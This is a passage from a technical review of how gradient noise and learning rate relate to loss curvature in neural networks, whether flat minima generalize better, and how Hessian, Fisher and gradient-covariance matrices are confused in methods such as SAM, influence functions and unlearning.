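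$$h\left(1 + \frac{n}{B}\right) \leq \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, full-batch gradient descent allows curvatures up to 20. With $B = 10$ and 90 steep directions, SGD allows curvatures only up to 2, and Wu and colleagues' bound is 3.3. With $B = 1{,}000$ and 10 steep directions, SGD's exact limit is 19.8 but their bound is 100, so the bound is useful mainly for small batches. Wu and colleagues observed the same trend in trained networks.

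In support of the assumption about $\mu$, Wu and colleagues prove that $\mu$ is at least 1 for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. In convolutional networks, they found that it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the model grew more than a hundredfold. They also show that a version of $\mu$ without the mean-gradient correction stays high if all examples have output gradients of similar size, measured with $F$. This condition is weaker than the decoupling that Mori and colleagues use, because it allows the errors to be very uneven.

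If $\|H\|_F$ at a minimum exceeds the limit, SGD leaves the minimum quickly. At twice the limit, the expected loss grows at least fourfold per step, so it rises from $10^{-6}$ to 1 in about ten steps. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained networks with full-batch descent until they had nearly converged, then switched to SGD with the same learning rate. The loss rose sharply within about ten steps in every model they examined. Because the minimum was stable for full-batch descent, the noise must have caused the escape. If noise stayed bounded as the loss rose, the loss could grow at most linearly with time.

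They also trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularization. The final Frobenius norms stayed within the bound and came close to it for VGG-16 and VGG-19. In smaller experiments, enlarging the network left the Frobenius norm almost unchanged but raised the trace considerably. The bound limits sharpness as measured by the Frobenius norm, but it would be wrong to report it as a limit on $\text{tr}(H)$.

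I read the result only as an upper bound on curvature. It rules out some minima but doesn't rank the rest, and the proof covers only squared error at zero loss. The result does answer the rescaling objection as it applies to training dynamics, because SGD updates the actual weights and the curvature in those weights determines stability.

### Full-batch descent at the edge of stability

Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise and still limits curvature. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the displacement grows if $\lambda > 2/\eta$. Cohen, Kaur and others observed in 2021 that the largest eigenvalue of $H$ reaches about $2/\eta$ during training and the weights then oscillate along its eigenvector, as described in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020). Researchers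 call this regime the edge of stability.

The two-weight network shows how oscillation can push curvature down without any randomness. With $\eta = 0.1$, the curvature limit is 20. Training starts at $w_1 = 4.6$ and $w_2 = 0.239$, near a solution with curvature 21.2. The output error starts at 0.1, changes sign at every step and grows to about 0.9. But each step also multiplies $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ by $1 - \eta^2r^2$, as in the earlier calculation of the balance between layers. The oscillation therefore brings the two weights closer together. Once the curvature is below 20, the oscillation dies out and training settles at a solution with curvature of about 18.7.

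The general mechanism comes from averaging the gradient over a fluctuation $\delta$ with mean zero and covariance $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla L(\theta + \delta)\right] \approx \nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{tr}(HV)$$

where the last gradient holds $V$ fixed. Descent therefore lowers the loss and, at the same time, lowers the curvature in whatever directions the weights are fluctuating. At the edge of stability they fluctuate along the top eigenvector, so the extra term lowers the largest eigenvalue. In larger networks, training also tends to move towards higher curvature. The two tendencies can balance near $2/\eta$, whereas the two-weight network has nothing to push its curvature back up.

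A higher learning rate leads to flatter solutions even without noise, so the correlation between $\eta$ and flatness in the older experiments is not by itself evidence for a noise mechanism. Experiments that vary the batch size at a fixed learning rate provide better evidence, because the full-batch limit of $2/\eta$ does not depend on the batch size $B$.

### Drift along the valley floor

Large networks usually have connected surfaces of weights that fit the training data equally well. Noise can move the weights along such a surface, and the averaging formula gives the direction. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues found this effect for label noise, where training adds fresh random noise to the targets at every step (*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, 2019).

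For squared error at a perfect fit, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ makes $S$ exactly $\sigma^2H$. The balance equation from earlier then gives $V = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}$ times the identity in the curved directions. Every curved direction fluctuates equally, so the extra force is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{tr}(HV) = -\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,\nabla\,\text{tr}(H)$$

and the weights slide towards lower trace. In the two-weight network this shrinks $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ by a fraction $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$ per step, the same rate as the direct calculation.

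The first proof covered only about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps of this slide, during which the weights move a distance of order $\eta^{0.4}$. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the analysis to $\eta^{-2}$ steps, long enough that the distance moved does not vanish as $\eta$ shrinks. Ignoring constants, this increases the number of steps covered at $\eta = 0.001$ from about 63,000 to a million.

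Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, allow larger learning rates. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ then contributes

$$-\frac{1}{2\eta}\log\left(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\right)$$

to the penalty instead of $\lambda/4$. At $\eta = 0.1$, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.26, close to the 0.25 of the simple formula. An eigenvalue of 19 contributes 15 rather than 4.75. Small learning rates therefore penalize the trace, while rates near the stability limit mostly penalize the largest eigenvalue.

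These proofs rely on a relation between noise and curvature that their own setup creates. For example, in their extension to two-class problems, Damian and colleagues flip each label with probability $p$ at every step. With the logistic loss, the network does best by giving the original label probability $1-p$, which matches how often it sees that label. The problem is therefore realizable by design, and $S$ and $H$ are equal at the minimum. With $p = 0.2$, both equal 0.16 times the average outer product of the output gradients. With squared error on labels of $\pm 1$, the factors are 0.64 for $S$ and 1 for $H$, so the matrices are only proportional.

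Damian and colleagues tested label flipping with $p = 0.2$ on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or weight decay. They started from two solutions that fitted the training set perfectly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The other came from a network that had memorized random labels before being trained on the true ones, and it had 48%. Training with label noise raised the first to the accuracy that ordinary SGD reached from a random start, and the second to within 1 percentage point of it. The trace of $H$ fell as accuracy rose. These runs are evidence for the drift, but they cannot show that the lower trace caused the better accuracy, because both changed together during training.

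Li and colleagues do prove a benefit for predictions in one model, a linear predictor with $d$ coefficients, each written as a difference of two squares. Only $k$ of the true coefficients are nonzero. A low trace corresponds to a small weighted sum of the absolute coefficients, which favours sparse solutions. Training with label noise recovers the true predictor from a number of examples proportional to $k\ln d$, while full-batch descent from very large initial weights needs a number proportional to $d$. With 1,000 Gaussian examples and 10,000 coefficients, the expected error of full-batch descent from such weights is at least 90% of the squared length of the true coefficient vector.

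The kind of flatness that training favours depends on the noise. Label noise favours a low trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. Li and colleagues show that isotropic noise instead penalizes the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues, so it favours a low product. Between a solution with eigenvalues 1 and 100 and one with eigenvalues 10 and 30, label noise favours the second, which has the lower trace (40 against 101), while isotropic noise favours the first, which has the lower product (100 against 300). This comparison ignores the random motion that isotropic noise also causes along the surface.

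Ordinary minibatch noise produces no such steady drift towards flat minima. Under squared error with $C \approx 2LH$, twice the loss replaces $\sigma^2$, so the drift towards low trace fades as the network fits its data. Damian and colleagues point out that at zero loss both the gradient and the noise vanish, so SGD stops moving. When the noise covariance is arbitrary, the penalty changes as the weights move. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever, which rules out any general theorem that SGD always decreases some fixed measure of sharpness.

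### Penalizing the Fisher trace early in training

If noise and large steps matter because they lower curvature, a direct penalty on curvature should be able to replace them. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues tried this with the trace of the Fisher information. They computed $F$ and not $C$: their penalty draws each label from the network's own predictions, and they explicitly distinguish it from the "empirical Fisher". (Jastrzębski also led *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, which used the actual labels.)

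Their penalty is the squared length of a minibatch's average gradient, computed with the sampled labels. They justify this shortcut by its strong correlation with $\text{tr}(F)$ during training. A better justification is that each example's gradient averages to zero when labels come from the model's predictions, so the expected penalty is exactly $\text{tr}(F)/B$ for independently drawn examples and labels. With the actual labels, the expected penalty is $\|g\|^2 + \text{tr}(S)/B$, which mixes noise with the mean gradient.

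They trained image classifiers with learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one, then added the penalty. The table gives test accuracy for three ways of choosing the labels in the penalty.

| Network and data | Best $\eta$ | Small $\eta$ | Small $\eta$, actual labels | Small $\eta$, model's labels ($F$) | Small $\eta$, uniformly random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67% | 52.57% | 56.44% | 56.73% | 55.41% |
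| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.09% | 58.51% | 64.42% | 66.41% | 66.39% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 36.86% | 47.35% | 49.87% | 48.26% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 53.96% | 46.38% | 57.68% | 57.05% | 58.15% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 71.32% | 75.73% | 79.66% | 79.76% |

The penalty on $F$ recovered all the accuracy lost to the small learning rate, and it did better than the penalty computed with actual labels in four of the five settings. But a penalty computed with uniformly random labels did about as well, so the experiment does not show that the benefit is specific to $F$. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the network's predictions are close to uniform early in training, in which case these last two penalties would be nearly the same. The Fisher penalty also closed the gap caused by large batches in the small CIFAR-10 network.

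Starting the penalty late in training left much of the accuracy gap in place. In another experiment, one network was trained with strong regularization and another with weak regularization for 20 epochs. Eight copies of each were then trained further with weak regularization. The copies that began with a low $\text{tr}(F)$ were more likely to end in minima with a low $\text{tr}(H)$. Theories that start at a minimum don't cover this early part of training.

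These results show that lowering $\text{tr}(F)$ early in training can substitute for a large learning rate. I find the stronger claim, that large learning rates work by lowering $\text{tr}(F)$, plausible but unproven. Penalizing $\text{tr}(F)$ also slows the memorization of wrong labels, which could improve predictions whether or not the final minimum is flat. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training labels were random, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.74% to 60.18%.

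### Which claims hold

| Claim | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SGD starts to leave a sharp minimum faster than isotropic noise of equal size would | Noise concentrated in steep directions | Survives |
| SGD cannot settle at a perfect fit if $\|H\|_F$ is too large | Squared error, alignment, noise that grows with the loss | Survives |
| Full-batch descent holds the largest eigenvalue of $H$ near $2/\eta$ | No gradient noise | Survives |
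| Label noise moves the weights towards low $\text{tr}(H)$ | $S$ proportional to $H$, which fresh label noise provides | Survives, for label noise |
| SGD stays exponentially longer in flat valleys | Noise that increases with curvature from one valley to another | Survives weakened: the direction holds under this condition, the size is unknown |
| A higher $\eta/B$ leads to flatter minima | Different conditions for different mechanisms | Survives weakened: experiments support it, but $\eta$ also acts without noise |
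| A lower $\text{tr}(F)$ early in training explains why large learning rates help | Evidence that the effect runs through $\text{tr}(F)$ | Survives weakened: a penalty on $\text{tr}(F)$ can replace the large rate |
| The average loss late in training reveals $\text{tr}(H)$ | $\text{tr}(S) = \text{tr}(H)$, or a known constant ratio | Fails |
| Ordinary SGD keeps moving towards flatter solutions after fitting the data | Noise that persists at zero loss and stays proportional to $H$ | Fails |

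## Whether curvature predicts generalization

Several mechanisms make training favour flat minima even after $C$ and $H$ are separated. This matters for predictions only if flat solutions have a smaller generalization gap. The Takeuchi information criterion (TIC), the 1976 formula that information-geometric sharpness resembles, estimates the gap from both matrices:

$$\text{generalization gap} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\text{tr}(H^{-1}C)$$

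Here $H$ and $C$ are averages over the whole data distribution, not just the training set. The formula assumes that the loss is a negative log-likelihood and that $N$ is large compared with the number of weights.

### How the training sample shifts the solution

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights with the lowest test loss. Over all data the average gradient at $\theta_0$ is zero, but over a sample of $N$ examples it is a random vector $g$ with covariance $C/N$. The training loss therefore slopes slightly at $\theta_0$, and its own minimum lies a short distance away, at about $\theta_0 - H^{-1}g$. $C$ sets the size of the push, and $H$ determines how far the push moves the solution and what the move costs. On average, the test loss at the shifted solution is higher than at $\theta_0$ by

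$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[g^\top H^{-1} g\right] = \frac{1}{2N}\,\text{tr}(H^{-1}C)$$

Moving from $\theta_0$ to the trained parameters lowers the training loss by the same amount as it raises the test loss, because the two losses have about the same curvature around their minima. The two losses are equal on average at $\theta_0$, so the gap between them after training is the rise plus the fall, which gives the TIC.

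For mean estimation, the formula is exact. With 100 data points of variance 4, $H = 1$ and $C = 4$, so the TIC is 0.04, which matches a direct calculation of the gap. If the variance is 1, both are 0.01. The curvature is the same in both cases, so any measure based on $H$ alone has the same value in both.

The derivation also conflicts with the usual picture of why flat minima generalize. In that picture, the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a shift of a given size raises the loss more in a sharp valley. But the size of the shift also depends on the curvature. In a valley with curvature $h$, adding a constant $s$ to the gradient moves the minimum a distance $s/h$. This shift raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}h(s/h)^2 = s^2/(2h)$, which falls as curvature rises. If two valleys have equal gradient variance and curvatures of 1 and 100, the gap is a hundred times smaller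 in the sharp one.

Flat minima generalize better only if the gradient noise $C$ falls faster than the curvature $H$ as minima get flatter. This may well happen. Zhang and colleagues compared directions at a single minimum and found that noise grew as roughly the 1.4th power of curvature. If the same law held between minima, a hundredfold rise in curvature would raise the generalization gap about sixfold.

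### What the criterion implies if C equals H

At a minimum of the loss, $H$ and $C$ transform in the same way under a change of variables, so the trace of $H^{-1}C$ stays the same, as the trace of $G^{-1}H$ did. Dinh and colleagues' objection therefore does not apply to the TIC.

If $C = H$, then $H^{-1}C$ is the identity and the TIC is the number of weights divided by $N$. This is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), an older estimate for models that can reproduce the true distribution of the data. A valley with curvature 1 and a valley with curvature 100 then have the same gap. If $C$ is proportional to $H$, the constant multiplies the result but the curvature still cancels.

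In early work on flat minima, Jastrzębski and colleagues used $C = H$ to argue that SGD finds flat minima, but under the TIC the same equality would make the generalization gap independent of flatness. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns matrices computed on the training set and the second concerns matrices over the whole population. But Jastrzębski and colleagues justified the equality by realizability, which makes the matrices equal over the whole population at the true parameters. Anyone who accepts that argument has little reason to expect flat minima to generalize better, at least where the TIC is accurate.

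### Testing the criterion on trained networks

Thomas and colleagues knew of no earlier test of the TIC on deep networks. They computed it for the same small image classifiers they had used to compare the three matrices, which varied in architecture, dataset, training-set size, learning rate and batch size. Across all of them, the TIC tracked the generalization gap closely, while the trace of $H$ was much more weakly related to it.

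They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 SVHN images, varying either the number of hidden units or the share of random labels. The TIC matched the gap better than either the AIC or a measure of the network's sensitivity to its inputs. A network with 70 hidden units has about 4,200 weights, more than twice the number of training images, so the TIC worked under conditions far from those assumed in its derivation.

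The way the TIC was estimated limits what the result shows. Most eigenvalues of $H$ in these networks are close to zero, and inverting them would make the TIC extremely large, so Thomas and colleagues discarded every eigenvalue smaller than a thousandth of the largest. A lower cutoff sometimes made the estimate very noisy, and a higher one made it far too small.

The cutoff also breaks the invariance. Suppose a model has two weights and $H$ and $C$ are both the identity, so the TIC is $2/N$. If we express the second weight in units a hundred times smaller, its eigenvalue drops to 0.0001, the cutoff removes it, and the estimate becomes $1/N$.

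The other choice was to compute both matrices on test images. The trace of $H$ also came from test images, so the comparison with it is fair in that respect. But $C$ depends on the network's errors on those images, which also determine the test loss. In the one-weight logistic model, $C/H$ is 0.01 when the model fits every label and 9.9 when it gets a tenth of them wrong. If the first case is the training set and the second is the test set, the TIC is about a thousand times smaller when computed from training data. The experiment is good evidence that the gap depends on noise as well as curvature, but it does not provide a way to predict the gap without test data.

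Replacing $H$ with $F$ barely reduced accuracy. Thomas and colleagues also tried the ratio $\text{tr}(C)/\text{tr}(F)$, which takes much less computation and worked best when the generalization gap was large.

### Counting directions instead of measuring curvature

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that flatness does predict the gap if one measures it with a "soft rank":

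$$\text{rank}_\lambda(H) = \text{tr}\left(H(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\right) = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}$$

Here $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on the weights. An eigenvalue much larger than $\lambda$ adds almost 1 to the sum, and a much smaller one adds almost nothing. The soft rank therefore counts the directions in which the data constrain the weights more strongly than the penalty does.

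The measure comes from a version of the TIC that includes weight decay, in which $H + \lambda I$ replaces $H$. Shoham and colleagues assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that among inputs with the same prediction, labels occur as often as the model predicts. They also assume that the model's errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. Under these conditions, $C = F = H$ over the whole population. As $N$ grows, $N$ times the expected gap is then at most the soft rank, and the difference between them shrinks as $\lambda$ does.

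The soft rank has been called a measure of flatness because it rises whenever an eigenvalue of $H$ rises. It is a weak measure, since it barely changes when an eigenvalue already much larger than $\lambda$ grows. With eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the soft rank is 2.0. Raising the largest eigenvalue to 1,000 increases the trace about tenfold but the soft rank by less than 0.001. The soft rank is closer to the parameter count in the AIC than to any quantity Keskar and colleagues measured.

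This also explains why rescaling layers barely changes the soft rank. In the two-weight network, again with $\lambda = 0.1$, the soft rank goes from 0.95 at $(1, 1)$ to 0.999 at $(10, 0.1)$, while the trace goes from 2 to 100. Weight decay also favours the balanced weights, so with it the sharp point $(10, 0.1)$ is no longer a minimum of the training objective.

Real networks are often badly calibrated. For these, Shoham and colleagues use the observation that $C$ is roughly proportional to $F$ in trained classifiers and estimate the gap as

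$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{tr}(C)}{\text{tr}(F)}\cdot\text{rank}_\lambda(F)$$

The ratio compares the model's errors with its predicted uncertainty, and the soft rank is a count of directions. Thomas and colleagues had used the ratio without the soft rank, which is harmless only if the soft rank hardly varies. If the ratio is 2, the soft rank is 1,000 and $N = 10{,}000$, the full estimate of the generalization gap is 0.2, but leaving out the soft rank gives 0.0002. In experiments by Shoham and colleagues, the ratio alone severely underestimated the gap.

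When a network overfits, its ratio of error to uncertainty can't be estimated from training data. Shoham and colleagues prove that if the network gives every training label a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$, the ratio on the training set is at most $2\epsilon$. On test data, the errors remain while the uncertainty shrinks, so the ratio grows. The soft rank doesn't have this problem, and Shoham and colleagues tested how well it orders networks by their generalization gap when it is computed from training data alone.

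The networks were small classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with various training-set sizes, weight decays, batch sizes and learning rates. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if a measure orders every pair of networks as the gap does, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses every pair.

| Measure, computed from $F$ on training data | Kendall's $\tau$ | Share of pairs in the right order |
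|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| $\frac{1}{2}\log\det(F/\lambda + I)$ | 0.82 | 91% |
| Soft rank, from the diagonal of $F$ only | 0.68 | 84% |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

The two standard measures of sharpness, the trace and the largest eigenvalue, predict the generalization gap poorly here. The soft rank predicts it well, but unlike the other two it contains the weight decay strength $\lambda$, which varied between the runs and affects the gap directly. Some of the soft rank's advantage may therefore come from $\lambda$ rather than from curvature. Its correlation with the gap also weakened in the networks that overfitted most.

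Shoham and colleagues interpret the TIC geometrically. If the distance between two weight settings reflects how differently they score individual examples, the metric is $C$ and the curvature is $C^{-1}H$. The TIC is the trace of the inverse of $C^{-1}H$, divided by $N$, so a sharper minimum in this geometry has a smaller generalization gap.

### Comparing many models at once

The networks in these tests are small. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) studies larger ones, mostly transformers. It focuses on adaptive sharpness, which does not change when the layers are rescaled. It sets out a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharp models do too.

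Neither held in any of their settings. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also tested 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies' error rates on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from about 45% to 95%, but no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

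A third collection consisted of versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with many settings. Sharpness did not predict which models did best on ordinary test images. On drawings, sketches and other unusual images, flatter models consistently did worse.

The learning rate explains much of this pattern. In most of these experiments, a higher learning rate led to flatter solutions, as stability theory suggests. When a network starts from random weights, a high learning rate often improves accuracy, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate damages features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset, so flatness rises while accuracy on unusual images falls. Sharpness therefore predicts generalization only in settings where the learning rate also predicts it.

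Da Silva and colleagues attribute the weak correlations between sharpness and generalization in transformers to the extra symmetries of attention. That cannot explain the weak correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues found for ResNet-18, a convolutional network without attention. They trained 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but across all the networks they kept, the reported correlations were only 0.30 and −0.36.

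The difference between the two comparisons helps reconcile this study with earlier ones. Jiang and others had found a strong correlation across many small image classifiers. But Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that such studies typically vary the learning rate, the batch size and similar settings, which all control the amount of noise in SGD. A correlation among models trained this way may reflect one underlying trend.

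They also give a theoretical reason not to expect a universal measure. Their example is a linear predictor whose coefficients $\beta_i = u_iv_i$ are products of two weights, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. With a suitable scaling for each weight, the average-case sharpness at a perfect fit is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest $|\beta_i|$. The coefficients $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ are therefore flatter than $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ by the average-case measure (1 against 2) but sharper by the worst-case measure (1 against 0.5). The average-case measure suits problems in which few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits problems in which all of them do, but the loss landscape doesn't show which kind of problem it is.

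Some recent evidence does link flatness to generalization. Taleghani and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between their version of relative flatness and generalization in families of convolutional networks. They also studied grokking, where a network generalizes only long after it has memorized its training set, and found that networks took much longer to generalize when a penalty kept them away from flat solutions. Because they intervened on flatness, this is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation would be, though only for one unusual kind of training.

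### Confident networks look flat

With cross-entropy, a network can become flatter just by becoming more confident. In the one-weight logistic model, raising the prediction from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the curvature from 0.0099 to 0.0010 without changing the predicted label. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) argues that large weights make the Hessian small by making predictions confident, so weight decay, which keeps the weights small, should lead to sharper solutions even when it improves generalization. Granziol confirmed this for models ranging from logistic regression to wide residual networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

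Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found the same pattern with measures intended to be unaffected by rescaling. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times under each of six conditions. Corresponding runs had the same initial weights and data order. The conditions combined weight decay, data augmentation (random rotations and crops) and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which updates the weights using the gradient computed a short step uphill. Higher scores in the last two columns mean sharper solutions.

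| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were more than a hundred times as sharp, by either score, as the flattest networks, which were the least accurate. The sharper networks mostly did better on corrupted images too. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a good solution to a hard task may have to be sharp.

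Their clearest support for this comes from a toy problem in which networks had to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. As the rings moved closer together, the solutions became sharper, but every network still classified all the test points correctly.

The CIFAR-10 results may have a simpler explanation. The baseline networks fitted every training image, while the best networks missed about 2% of them. A network that is less certain on its training data has higher curvature under cross-entropy, whatever function it has learned. The Fisher–Rao norm is also usually defined with $F$, but this study's formula uses the gradient of the training loss with the actual labels, so it shrinks as the network fits those labels, as $C$ does.

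In another experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after randomizing 20% of the labels, then measured sharpness with the original labels. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 108, about 3,500-fold. Relative flatness, which does not depend on the labels, rose only from 34 to 39. The Fisher–Rao norm rose mainly because the network's confident predictions disagreed with many of the original labels.

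The pattern also has exceptions. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made solutions sharper and slightly lowered test accuracy, from 53.0% to 52.1%. On TinyImageNet, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm. Mason-Williams and colleagues found no level of sharpness that was best across tasks, and they leave the causal question open. Their results are strong evidence against ranking differently trained networks by these scores, but much weaker evidence that sharpness itself helps.

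### What the success of SAM shows

Foret, Kleiner and others introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM has improved many image classifiers. It could help for some reason other than flatness, though people often cite its success as evidence that flat minima generalize better. In the CIFAR-10 table, SAM raised the baseline's accuracy by 7 percentage points and made the solution sharper by both scores.

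In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) examine the two claims separately in a problem simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The model is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the loss is squared error, and sharpness means the trace of $H$. They ask whether every solution with the lowest possible trace generalizes, and whether SAM with a batch size of 1 finds a solution that generalizes.

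| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM generalize in experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

In the first row, flatness is the reason the network generalizes. A low trace limits the size of the weights, which lets the network learn the rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. A standard method that keeps the network's features fixed needs a number at least proportional to $d^2$.

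The guarantee no longer holds when the network has bias terms. A hidden unit with a bias can be active on one training example and inactive on all the others. A network with one such unit per example memorizes the training set, and Wen and colleagues prove that it has the lowest possible trace. With 100 examples and $d = 30$, it labels 100 of about a billion possible inputs correctly and fails on the rest. Another network has exactly the same trace and classifies every input correctly, so minimizing the trace does not favor it over the network that memorizes.

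The last row is the strongest evidence against the usual explanation. It covers networks with layer normalization, which divides each example's hidden activations by their overall length. Some of the flattest solutions again fail to generalize, but SAM finds one that does. It must do so because of something other than low sharpness, and Wen and colleagues do not know what.

In language models, by contrast, SAM lowers sharpness without helping. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained transformers to predict the next token of web text. The models trained with SAM usually had a higher validation loss than those trained with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, even though each SAM step requires more computation.

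To find out why, they split SAM's effect using the two parts of the Hessian, the GGN and the residual. To first order, SAM adds the same gradient penalty that Dauphin and colleagues tested, so each update contains the product $Hg$, to which both parts contribute. In vision transformers, the two contributions were similar in size for most of training. In language models, the GGN contribution dominated after the first few steps. The two contributions also tended to point in opposing directions, so they partly cancelled.

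The GGN contains the factor $\text{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$, which shrinks as predictions become more confident, whether or not they are right. SAM can therefore reduce sharpness in a language model by making it overconfident. Granziol described the same effect, but here the training objective directly favors it.

Singh and colleagues then removed the GGN part. Their method, Functional-SAM, takes the derivatives of the network's outputs at the shifted weights but the output errors at the original weights. It beat both AdamW and SAM over the same number of steps, in models of up to at least a billion parameters, and adjusting the shift with Adam's scaling improved it further. The comparison with AdamW favors the method somewhat, because each step takes as much computation as a SAM step, which is more than an AdamW step takes. Still, the experiment shows that total curvature is the wrong target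 for these models, because two ways of lowering it had opposite effects on validation loss.

Researchers have since applied SAM to the later stages of language-model training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and works with the model's outputs before the softmax. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses SAM in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and reports that SAM counteracts the tendency of such training to concentrate probability on a narrow set of responses. SAM could have this effect whether or not flatter weights generalize better.

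## What the confusion changes in methods used for AI safety

Researchers in AI safety also use curvature to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, preserve skills through later training, remove the influence of selected data and estimate how certain a model is. The theory behind these methods usually starts from the Hessian $H$, but the code computes a different matrix.

| Method | Matrix in the theory | Matrix in common implementations |
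|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Inverse of $H$ | Inverse of an approximate GGN, or of $C$ |
| Elastic weight consolidation | $F$, standing in for $H$ on the old task | Diagonal of $C$, or squared minibatch gradients |
| Unlearning | $H$ on the data to keep | A "Fisher" estimate, or Adam's squared gradients |
| Laplace approximation | Inverse of $H$ | Inverse of the GGN |

### Tracing behaviour to training data

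An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Suppose we add $\epsilon$ times the loss on example $m$ to the training loss. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero again, so to first order the weights move by $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_m$. The loss on a query $q$ then changes by

$$-\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_q^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_m$$

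Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the example. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where $H$ is invertible, and large networks rarely satisfy this.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replace $H$ with the GGN plus a damping term $\lambda I$. Following earlier work by Bae and others, they justify this by using a different objective, which gives example $m$ slightly more weight and penalizes changes in the weights and in the model's outputs on the training data. The output penalty is smallest at the current outputs, so its slope there is zero and the residual part of its Hessian vanishes. The GGN is then the exact curvature of the output penalty, even if training stopped early. But the scores now describe a small adjustment to the existing model, which may differ from retraining without the example.

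For a language model with softmax outputs, the GGN equals $F$. Grosse and colleagues do not confuse $F$ with $C$. They estimate $F$ with labels drawn from the model and warn that using the training labels would give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

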